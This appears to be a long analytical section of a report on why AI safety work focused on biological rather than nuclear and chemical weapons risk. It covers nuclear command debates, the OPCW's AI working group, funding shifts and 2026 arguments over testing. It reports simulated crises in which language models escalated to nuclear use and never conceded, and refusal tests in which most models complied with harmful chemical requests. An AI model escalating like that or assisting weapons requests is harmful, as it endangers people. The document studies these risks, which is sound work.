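States also disagree about what human control means. Daryl Kimball's Arms Control Today editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because there are no agreed definitions and no agreed way to hold states to it. Kimball proposes a binding commitment by the major nuclear powers, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time, with or without AI.

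Interest increased in 2026, but the nuclear powers did little. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The November issue of Arms Control Today carried two features on the subject. One of them, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), discusses how to turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that speakers at a forum held before a treaty conference in New York warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

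That conference reviewed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members. On 4 December its 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

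### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most early writing on AI and deterrence was theoretical, but language models made experiments possible. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

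The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind for battlefield use. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
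| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 did not choose either of the all-out wars that make it look the most dangerous in the last column. Both resulted from a rule that Payne had included to imitate accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once.

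Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games, but in 100% of those in games with a time limit. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made it look much more restrained than it was under time pressure. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

These results are weak evidence about what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". The games had winners and losers, and some of the leaders' profiles described them as inclined to take risks, so a model that escalated may only have been following its assigned role. No humans played the same games for comparison.

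Jensen and colleagues found a much lower rate of nuclear use in a simpler test. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five actions in a single crisis decision, and repeated every question five times. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies count. An average game in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, so its two players made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

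1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

So even models as restrained as those in the simpler test would use nuclear weapons in nearly half of such games. The rest of the gap to 95% probably comes from the pressure of the game and from one side's escalation provoking the other's.

The models were also inconsistent in the simpler test. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An official who asked a model once would not know that it might answer differently the next time. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. They also had no answers from human experts to compare with the models'.

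### Who took part and whom they addressed

The nuclear specialists and AI researchers had met by 2017, at three RAND workshops with 16, 19 and 15 participants. At the second, in San Francisco, seven participants described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. Nuclear weapons experts from the national laboratories also attended. Geist and Lohn noted that the AI researchers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

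The meetings did not produce a shared research programme, perhaps partly because the two groups worried about different futures. Many AI safety researchers were thinking about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as largely irrelevant to nuclear strategy, reasoning that it would either save or destroy humanity whatever happened to nuclear weapons. They concentrated on AI that was useful but still made mistakes.

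The nuclear specialists mostly wrote for governments and the experts who advise them. RAND invited officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department to its third workshop. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), a short version of RAND's study, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that nuclear scientists founded in 1945. AI safety researchers were more likely to post on their own forums or write machine-learning papers.

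The funders were different too. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a longtime supporter of international security work, funded the project behind SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). RAND paid for its study from donations and its own income. Geist had earlier held nuclear security fellowships from the MacArthur and Stanton foundations. None of this money came from Open Philanthropy.

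Some people and organisations did work on both subjects. Lohn later joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute has funded research on the effects of nuclear war and gave Petrov a posthumous award in 2018. In 2023 it released a short film about AI in nuclear command and control. In July 2026 Kimball sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, and Jason Pruet of OpenAI. Pruet had previously run an AI office at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

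The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a study of AI in nuclear weapon systems in 2021. Jill Hruby, who co-wrote it, became head of the NNSA that summer and still led the agency when it began testing what the chatbot Claude knew about weapons.

### Why a large community was not enough

Nuclear weapons had a large expert community, but that didn't put them near the top of AI safety's agenda. The specialists had institutes, journals, funders and access to governments, and some had discussed AI with its developers years before Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific to study biological risks. Yet the WMDP benchmark left out nuclear weapons, and OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk.

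The specialists had more success with governments. The UN voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command and control eight years after RAND's workshops, though the specialists were not solely responsible. SIPRI reports that policymakers have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and several of the resolution's sponsors had already campaigned against nuclear weapons for years.

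RAND and NTI are useful to compare because both had nuclear and biological specialists. RAND worked on AI and nuclear issues before it worked on AI and biology, but Open Philanthropy's 2023 funding to RAND was for AI and biosecurity. In 2024, NTI started a forum on AI and biology for AI developers and biosecurity experts. At both organisations, the biological specialists developed closer ties to AI companies than the nuclear specialists did, though both groups had the same access to officials.

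Ties to AI developers therefore seem to have mattered more than the number of experts, but those ties may have formed in biology because companies could do more about biological risk. A company can test whether its model gives dangerous answers about viruses and block them, but it cannot inspect a secret Russian warning system or persuade a government to give up plans for prompt retaliation. It can restrict how its military customers use its models, as Anthropic tried with the Pentagon in 2026, but that depends more on contracts and politics than on a safety team's tests.

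Nuclear specialists also had good reason to leave uplift aside and study AI's effect on nuclear war first. Most of them regarded fissile material, not knowledge, as the main obstacle to building a new bomb, and a war fought with existing warheads could kill far more people than one crude bomb.

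## The chemical weapons treaty body takes up AI

Members of the OPCW's permanent scientific advisory board discussed AI at a workshop in 2017, more than five years before Gryphon Scientific began testing chatbots for Anthropic. The OPCW also had inspectors, laboratories and, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, 193 member states. The Biological Weapons Convention had nothing comparable. Having a strong institution was not enough to bring chemical weapons early attention in AI safety.

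### From a 2017 workshop to the 2026 report

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a working group on the subject, traces the board's interest to 2012, when it noted the growth of shared chemical databases. In 2018 the board included a separate section on AI and related methods in its report to a review conference, where members review the treaty about every five years. It held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, and in 2023 it advised the OPCW to watch the risks and opportunities closely.

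The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April the director-general invited ten outside experts to explain what AI could do. IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture took part, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risk. In July the director-general announced the working group. In October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat for 190 people from governments, universities, the chemical industry and other organisations. The working group began its one-year mandate in January 2025 and published its report in March 2026. Another conference was held in Hangzhou, China, later that year.

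The advisers had noticed AI early, but until 2024 their main recommendation was to keep monitoring it. In 2023 Gryphon took only months to write questions, test models and brief the White House. An advisory board that answers to a director-general, who answers to 193 governments, moves more slowly. The working group's report was already online when the director-general told governments about it in March 2026, but the board still had to formally adopt it and the director-general still had to endorse it.

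### Who sat on the working group

The group had 15 members from 14 countries. Three sat on the advisory board and 12 were outside experts, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Eight members worked at universities, most of them as chemists. The others came from Google DeepMind, Accenture, the chemical software company Chemical.AI, the chemical database provider CAS, a Chinese research academy, the Austrian armed forces and South Korea's military academy.

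None of the members or listed speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or an organisation devoted to AI safety. The group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help draft the report.

Four subgroups divided up the work:

| Subject | Length in the report | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and automating the production of chemicals | 16 pages | Monitor the field, contact software vendors, list signs of misuse |
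| Data | 26 pages | Use AI to process members' declarations; build a secure chatbot for staff |
| Predicting chemical properties and combining sensor data | 17 pages | Improve detection; search for dangerous chemicals that the treaty does not list |
| Simulation and training | 12 pages | Train inspectors in virtual reality |

Sections with headings about misuse take up about ten of these 71 pages. Of the report's 16 recommendations, eight concern the OPCW's own use of AI, and two concern helping member states to use it safely and recognise misuse. The other six are about monitoring and outreach, and only two of those six deal mainly with misuse.

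This balance makes sense for an inspectorate. About 90 members submit declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, so OPCW staff have to type in the data. The organisation therefore cannot easily search its records for suspicious discrepancies, such as exports that do not match another country's declared imports. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has AI tools for similar paperwork, and the working group largely recommended following its example.

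The director-general asked the group to consider AI's opportunities as much as its risks, and to identify which applications were mature enough for the OPCW to adopt. Measuring uplift was not part of its instructions. The group's members relied on published research and 26 presentations, so their report contains expert judgement about chemical risk but no new measurements of what a beginner could do with a model.

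### Planning software and automated laboratories

The group's most worrying findings concern software that works out how to make a given molecule. Chemists use it to save time on ordinary research. Making a highly toxic chemical has historically required experience as well as materials and equipment, and the group concluded that the software can do some of the work that once depended on experience. Some vendors offer it without checking who their users are.

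Automated laboratories could make misuse harder to detect. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment. A RAND study identified 15 organisations that run them. A "self-driving" laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment. Governments that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss a customer who never has to buy or handle either. The group therefore wanted these laboratories to check and log their users.

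Experts who addressed the group disagreed about how far AI and automation had advanced in chemistry. The OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) records that the subgroup on synthesis regarded planning as "largely a solved problem" and remote automated production as not yet reliable. At the same meeting, Stanisław Jastrzębski, of the software company molecule.one, argued that planning was the main bottleneck and that 30% to 50% of chemical reactions fail. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist and member of the group, thought truly predictive models of chemistry were decades away.

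Failure rates like these matter because most syntheses take several steps. If each step failed 35% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that five steps in a row would all work is:

0.65⁵ ≈ 12%

A trained chemist can find out what went wrong and try again, but a beginner may not be able to. This supports the view that tacit knowledge still protects against chemical attacks. Jastrzębski had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, since molecule.one sells planning software. The remarks also date from April 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In its final report, the group described AI agents that can coordinate several stages of design with little guidance.

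### A vendor list and safeguards borrowed from biology

The group's most specific recommendation about misuse is that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning tools, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The OPCW would tell the vendors about the treaty and try to persuade them to adopt safeguards. The group also proposed a list of warning signs of misuse for national authorities, and partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

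The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the OPCW can only use persuasion. The treaty binds states, which must apply it to companies through their own laws. The OPCW's head of verification told the group's first meeting that almost a third of members had not yet passed laws to enforce their obligations. A vendor in one of those countries could ignore the OPCW without breaking any national law on chemical weapons.

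The vendor list also targets specialised chemistry software, so it might not include the companies behind the leading chatbots. The group warned that large language models could undermine the treaty. At its third meeting, in September 2025, members discussed working with generative AI developers to watch for misuse, but OPCW (2025) lists this as a long-term idea. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had put safeguards on their leading models, mostly based on biological tests.

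For safeguards that vendors might adopt, the group turned to biology. It drew on a 2025 analysis of biological AI models by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, who proposed "red-flag" tests to find models that could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The group noted that this work was mainly about biology, but thought that similar measures might suit chemical software:

- checking users' identities and, where appropriate, their purpose;
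- blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals;
- testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

Two of Pannu's co-authors, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes, had helped build the 2023 system that refused most but not all requests to make illegal drugs and known chemical weapons. Like the researchers behind the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, they had started with a chemical example and then worked on biology. So the chemical treaty's advisers used a model for safeguards that biosecurity specialists had helped write.

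Identity checks should work about as well in chemistry as in biology, though filters may raise more false alarms. None of the measures would do much about open-source software that people have already downloaded, the kind of tool the group wanted the OPCW to watch most closely.

The group also suggested that the OPCW use AI to search for dangerous chemicals that the treaty's lists do not cover. This would resemble the 2022 experiment, except that an inspectorate would run the search to prepare for new threats. The OPCW would also have to keep the hazardous findings secret.

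### What biology had instead

The two treaties ban their weapons in similar terms, but the institutions behind them are very different.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | The OPCW, with several hundred people | A support unit in Geneva with a handful of people |
| Checks on members | Declarations and inspections | Mainly members' reports to one another |
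| Permanent scientific advisers | Yes | No |
| Collective expert study of AI | A one-year working group | A trial meeting organised by science academies |

The trial meeting took place in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. IAP, a global network of science academies, brought together 38 experts from 32 countries to show how a scientific advisory body for the biological convention might work. The experts used AI as the test topic and called for continuous review of AI trends. The chemical treaty had given this advisory role to an official board in the 1990s.

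Organizations outside government, such as Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio, filled other gaps. Besides its forum on AI and biology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched an independent body in Geneva that promotes DNA screening. An AI company that wanted advice on biological weapons had no inspectorate to consult, so it went to a consultancy that could start immediately.

The weakness of the biological convention gave outsiders a reason to get involved. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord pointed out that the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Effective altruists look for serious problems that others neglect, and chemical weapons fit that description poorly because a large official body in The Hague already worked on them.

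However, the lack of an established institution does not by itself attract people to a field. AI safety has largely ignored radiological weapons, even though no treaty specifically bans them and no inspectorate is dedicated to them. Outsiders moved into biology partly because they believed that a pandemic could kill millions. The OPCW also did not prevent anyone from working on chemistry, and a consultancy could have written chemical questions for a chatbot in 2023 without asking it.

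### Did the OPCW reassure outsiders or occupy the experts?

Outsiders may have paid less attention to chemical weapons because they thought the OPCW was dealing with them. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpiles in July 2023, just as AI companies were warning Congress about biological risk. A casual reader of the news could have concluded that the chemical problem was nearly over.

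There is little direct evidence that AI developers reasoned this way. xAI cited existing non-proliferation regimes but tested its models on chemistry anyway. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the OPCW's work as a reason for putting biological tests first. Developers may still have felt reassured without writing it down, especially if they had decided not to study chemical risks.

The other possibility is that the OPCW kept chemical weapons experts busy with governments and industry, leaving them less time for AI companies. *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), a speech to the OPCW's governing council in March 2026, gives an idea of the workload. It has 13 paragraphs on Syria, Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny before it mentions AI, in a paragraph that also covers drones. In Syria alone, inspectors still had to assess more than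 100 sites and had settled only seven of 26 questions about the old government's weapons programme.

The OPCW's AI work also served its members more than AI developers. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes its first AI training programme, held in Shanghai for 39 people from 28 countries. The programme was mainly for developing economies, some of which feared falling further behind in the technology. A separate research competition selected four AI projects, all intended to help the OPCW identify chemicals or investigate their use. This work is sensible for an organisation that depends on its members' consent, but companies cannot use it to learn whether their chatbots can help a poisoner.

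The working group also could not campaign for its findings. Hotchkiss, who is secretary to the advisory board, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describe the group's analysis as "policy-neutral" and say that political questions are left to the director-general and member states. Casagrande, who took test tubes to the White House, was free to campaign. In Kingdon's terms, the OPCW had specialists who could refine proposals, but it did not encourage them to become policy entrepreneurs.

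The OPCW's contacts with Google DeepMind complicate this explanation. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the subgroup on synthesis. His colleague Joana Iljazi told the first meeting how the company assesses whether its most advanced models could help with chemical weapons, and invited members to contribute to AI safety work. So by 2025 chemical weapons experts had a link to a leading AI developer, but it came two years after Gryphon's work for Anthropic and mostly brought knowledge about AI into the OPCW. The published record does not show the OPCW designing tests for any AI company.

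Companies have since begun recruiting their own specialists in chemical weapons. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and that OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job on biological and chemical risks. Sofi objects that such staff answer to their employers, while the OPCW, which has the relevant expertise, cannot make a company share its test results. The objection is fair, but hiring specialists may be the quickest way for a company to improve its chemical tests. Anthropic expanded its chemical testing in 2026, as the expert-community explanation would predict, though the timing alone doesn't show that the new staff were the reason.

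On balance, the evidence favours the second explanation. The OPCW's workload, limited mandate and focus on member states are well documented, while the idea that it reassured outsiders rests mostly on one remark by xAI and a plausible guess. Both explanations could be true, and neither replaces the one based on scale. Even a more active OPCW would have had to persuade people who ranked chemical weapons low because they could not imagine a chemical attack killing millions.

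### The halt in American funding

In October 2026 Gregory Koblentz, who studies chemical and biological weapons at George Mason University, warned that the OPCW could not take the support of the United States, its main supporter, for granted. He reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The halt came at a bad time, because the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in Syria was letting inspectors see far more than before. In *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, Stricker (2026) pointed out that the State Department itself had described the affected agencies as directly advancing American security.

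By mid-October the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). On 23 November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the OPCW was missing about €21 million, a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December and might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

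The halt came years after the AI safety field put biology first, so it cannot be why the field did so. But it could easily delay the OPCW's response to AI, because the working group had recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, building new computer systems and monitoring a fast-moving industry, all of which cost money. The United States and the European Union had paid for the group's activities. Even before the crisis, inspection staff had said that tight budgets limited their use of AI, drones and satellite images.

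The crisis may also help test whether outsiders neglected chemical risk because they trusted the OPCW. If so, some of the funders and companies that built up the biological work should now take more interest in chemistry. By early December the shortfall had been public for less than two months, too short a time for new grants or tests to appear.

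## The 2026 argument that attention is in the wrong place

In 2025 and 2026, several specialists in unconventional weapons argued that people concerned about AI and weapons were focused on the wrong weapons, but they disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted AI companies to take chemical weapons and explosives as seriously as pandemics. Others thought the alarm about AI was itself the problem and wanted officials to turn their attention back to the weapons that armies use now.

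### The case for testing more kinds of weapon

In February 2026, Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank, argued in *Time* for wider testing. Their complaint came partly from the field that had gained most from the attention to biology, which counts against the view that biosecurity specialists simply promote their own subject.

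According to the 2026 argument, companies and their advisers focus too much on one kind of attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and too little on states and organised groups. Many uplift trials do recruit only beginners, but the companies' upper thresholds cover more capable attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic as assessing what a well-resourced team could do with that model.

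Hersman and Nelson also argue that a pandemic test cannot substitute for a test on sarin, explosives or a non-contagious biological agent, because the technical steps differ. They complain that companies publish pandemic tests without detailing whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. This was largely true of OpenAI and Anthropic in February, but other developers had published more. Shanghai AI Lab had reported results from five chemistry tests the previous July, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* had described two in January.

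They suspect that companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly for lack of classified data. The explanation fits nuclear weapons well, since OpenAI itself gave this reason, but it fits chemistry poorly because so much of the chemical literature is open.

Their most original claim is that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo mostly went the other way, turning to sarin as its biological work failed. The sect's sarin attack in Matsumoto was a rehearsal of a kind for the one in Tokyo nine months later, but both were chemical. Police might have prevented the Tokyo attack if they had traced the first one to the sect. To catch a rehearsal, an AI company also has to monitor what its users ask, because testing a model before release cannot reveal who will practise with it.

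The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had published a narrower warning six months earlier. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, argued that AI makes it "marginally but consequentially more probable" that someone will make and use a nerve agent. Jogalekar expects the official lists of controlled chemicals, which governments update by international agreement, to fall far behind the software. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to list the nerve agent Novichok after its first use.

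Jogalekar accepts that AI may not lead to a wave of attacks, but argues that even a few more successful ones could disrupt a country's politics. Slow updates to the lists are a problem for officials who monitor chemical sales, but less so for the treaty's ban, which does not depend on the lists. Jogalekar also assumes, contrary to Ekins's account, that some of the molecules from the 2022 experiment would fall outside the lists. The article does not measure how much a model helps anyone, so it supports testing models for chemical risk but cannot replace the results of those tests.

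### The case for less alarm

Al Mauroni, who has worked on American military defence against chemical and biological weapons for 40 years, replied directly to Hersman and Nelson in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He doubts that a lack of information is what stops people from using these weapons. He imagines an angry loner with a high-school education and an AI model that answers every question. This person would still have to handle dangerous material safely, turn it into a working weapon, release it in the right place and tell nobody, which would be much harder than buying a rifle.

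Mauroni relies on a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, which listed five things a biological attacker must be able to do. Mauroni grants that a model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing an organism, but not with obtaining the right strain or dispersing it. This concession is significant because it implies that AI might supply some of the laboratory skill that Sundaram regards as the bottleneck.

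Computer-based experiments also suggest that information makes some difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so users may get more out of them with practice. But nobody in the study had to obtain or disperse anything, and Mauroni's argument relies on the difficulty of those two steps.

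Mauroni also challenges the other side to name a terrorist group or state that wants AI for this purpose. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reported in October that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users who hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are a partial answer at best, since people may hide their location because Anthropic does not serve their country, and some legitimate research involves the same questions.

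The point about the rifle is a good explanation of why such attacks are rare. It does not cover someone who, like Asahara, wants to kill more people than is possible with a rifle.

In August, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) shifted their focus from attackers to policymakers in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They argue that imagined AI bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses real chemical weapons in Ukraine. They say that technical advisers who knew the weapons guided the debate during the Cold War, but that people from neighbouring fields filled it with untested scenarios after the attacks of September 2001. They argue that outsiders are doing so again because the government has closed the forums where its own specialists met policymakers. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon dissolved an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019, and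 a regular conference on weapons of mass destruction stopped after 2023.

Two of these three closures came before ChatGPT, which fits the claim that outsiders moved into an existing gap. But some of those who warned about biological risk, such as the former weapons inspector Casagrande, were hardly outsiders. Arnold and Mauroni both belong to the community whose loss of influence they describe. Arnold spent more than a decade supporting the destruction of American chemical weapons. Both men have an interest in this diagnosis, just as biosecurity specialists have an interest in theirs.

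The complaint about neglected weapons is also stronger against defence officials than against AI companies, which can do almost nothing about gas attacks in Ukraine.

Arnold and Mauroni do see a role for AI developers, and suggest they help pay for a University of Maryland database on violent groups and unconventional weapons, which the US government stopped funding in 2024. Hersman and Nelson want a closer arrangement, in which staff with security clearances would combine secret intelligence with companies' data on suspicious users. Mauroni doubted this would ever happen, but the NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear conversations had already come fairly close.

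### The defence of putting biology first

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that biological risk can still come first even if chemical attacks are more likely, because only a weapon that spreads by itself could plausibly kill millions without a war. It adds that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000, and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion. These figures are rough, but a nerve agent attack would not require a government to develop a new vaccine for its whole population.

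Coefficient Giving, the main private funder of work on biological risk, reasons in much the same way. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes a programme of more than 140 grants and $260 million, and notes that COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths in five years. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that when the company tightened its safeguards in 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, worried that someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that governments need to build layered defences before anyone proves that AI-enabled bioweapons work.

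Testing capacity is also scarce. For the trial at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, who produced about 700 plans, including revised ones. Experts graded each plan at least four times, for a total of about 2,800 gradings. A company that can run such a trial for only one weapon has good reason to choose the one that could kill the most people.

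This argument supports spending more on biology, but not necessarily spending nearly everything on it. The value of the next test depends on its chance of revealing something new and on how much harm the knowledge could prevent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a warning about biology would prevent 20 times as many deaths as a warning about chemistry. A company has run nine biological tests, and a tenth has a 1% chance of revealing anything new. Its first chemical test has a 30% chance. Counting the harm prevented by a chemical warning as 1, the two tests are worth:

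tenth biological test = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2

first chemical test = 0.30 × 1 = 0.3

The chemical test is worth more, even though biology is by far the greater danger. That would reverse if a biological warning would prevent 100 times as many deaths as a chemical one. The choice therefore depends on both the worst-case ranking and how much the existing biological tests have left undiscovered.

Surveys that might help with the ranking often combine chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers assessed 24 AI risks, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave the category that includes help with chemical or biological weapons a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Because the category combines the two, readers cannot tell how much of the 12%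 comes from chemical weapons.

### What would show that chemistry tests add information

A chemistry test adds information only if its result can't be predicted from a biology test. Companies could check this by running both tests on many models and counting how often the results differ. A few models that gave little help with biology but significant help with chemistry would be strong evidence for Hersman and Nelson's argument.

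Finding none would be weaker evidence for the other side. If 14% of all models were cases of this kind, a sample of 20 would still include none about 5% of the time:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

The Amazon trial covered only one model, but Gupta and colleagues concluded from it that "each domain must be evaluated independently". The model did not improve the science in the chemical plans, but when people used it to revise a plan, it came close to materially improving the practical side, which a virology quiz would not have shown. On the lowest of several averages, the graders gave the chemical plans made with the model an 11% chance of causing the intended casualties, compared with 2.6% for the biological plans. These percentages include what people could have done without the model, so they do not measure uplift.

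Shanghai AI Lab found that all the leading models it tested easily beat the human expert score of 43.3% on the chemistry questions in WMDP. A test that every leading model passes is little help in judging the next one, so a company would do little to answer Hersman and Nelson by publishing another score on it.

The lab's refusal tests were more informative. Most models complied with openly harmful chemical requests, and two models refused only about a third of the requests in one test. The best comparison would be with how the same models respond to harmful biological requests. If they refused those much more often, that would suggest that safeguards designed with biology in mind protect less well against chemical misuse.

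Such tests are voluntary, and OpenAI still prioritizes biological ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which results would show that a model has reached a chemical or biological threshold.

### Whether attention to one risk takes it from another

Within a company, risks from different weapons can compete for attention, as they did when Anthropic skipped its own chemical tests of Claude Opus 4. But most technical experts cannot switch from one weapon to another. Amazon recruited 12 to grade the chemical plans and 12 to grade the biological ones. The competition is for money, managers' time and people with broader skills, such as the 32 specialists in terrorism, crime and security whom Amazon shared across all four weapons. Anthropic expanded its chemical testing in 2026 while still adding biological tests, so a fast-growing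 company can do more of both.

Government budgets are tighter. Mauroni quotes Junaid Nabi of RAND's School of Public Policy, who argues that American spending on natural pandemics crowds out defences against deliberate attacks, such as watching for unusual equipment purchases. In the United States, much of the work on both biosecurity and other weapons has shrunk since 2024. The White House lost biosecurity staff, the Maryland database lost its funding, and the OPCW did not receive most of its American dues for 2026. General cuts explain this better than competition between weapons, because biosecurity should have grown if fear of AI bioweapons had crowded out work on other weapons.

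Private grants for biosecurity probably diverted little money from chemical security, which had no comparable funder to lose. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for work on engineered biological threats and cited existential risk from advances in AI and biotechnology. Without this programme, the money would more likely have gone to other causes popular with effective altruists than to reducing the risk from chemical weapons.

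### Signs of change

Anthropic began looking for its chemical weapons specialist before Hersman and Nelson complained. One copy of its job advert, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), is dated 13 January, a month before their article. A later copy lists duties including designing tests covering chemical weapons and explosives, and reviewing users' conversations for misuse, which might help a company notice a rehearsal. Anthropic listed experience at organisations such as the OPCW as an advantage.

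The similar post at OpenAI offered up to $455,000, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Upstarts Media looked for chemical weapons and explosives jobs at other AI startups and found none, so the hiring may not extend far beyond these two companies.

The companies' automated tests have changed less than their job adverts. The newest test that MCNAIR found for Anthropic's upper threshold was introduced in May 2026 and requires a model to design RNA sequences.

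Researchers outside the companies have also begun to consider the weapons together. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a RAND research agenda for all four kinds of weapon, based on five workshops with experts in AI safety and CBRN deterrence. In October, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* made nine predictions about how such an attack might happen, and treated cyber, biological and chemical attacks all as credible.

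On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told a forum in Doha that the agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, including rogue actors using it to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. Her main warning was about cyber disruption, and Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) does not report her mentioning nuclear weapons.
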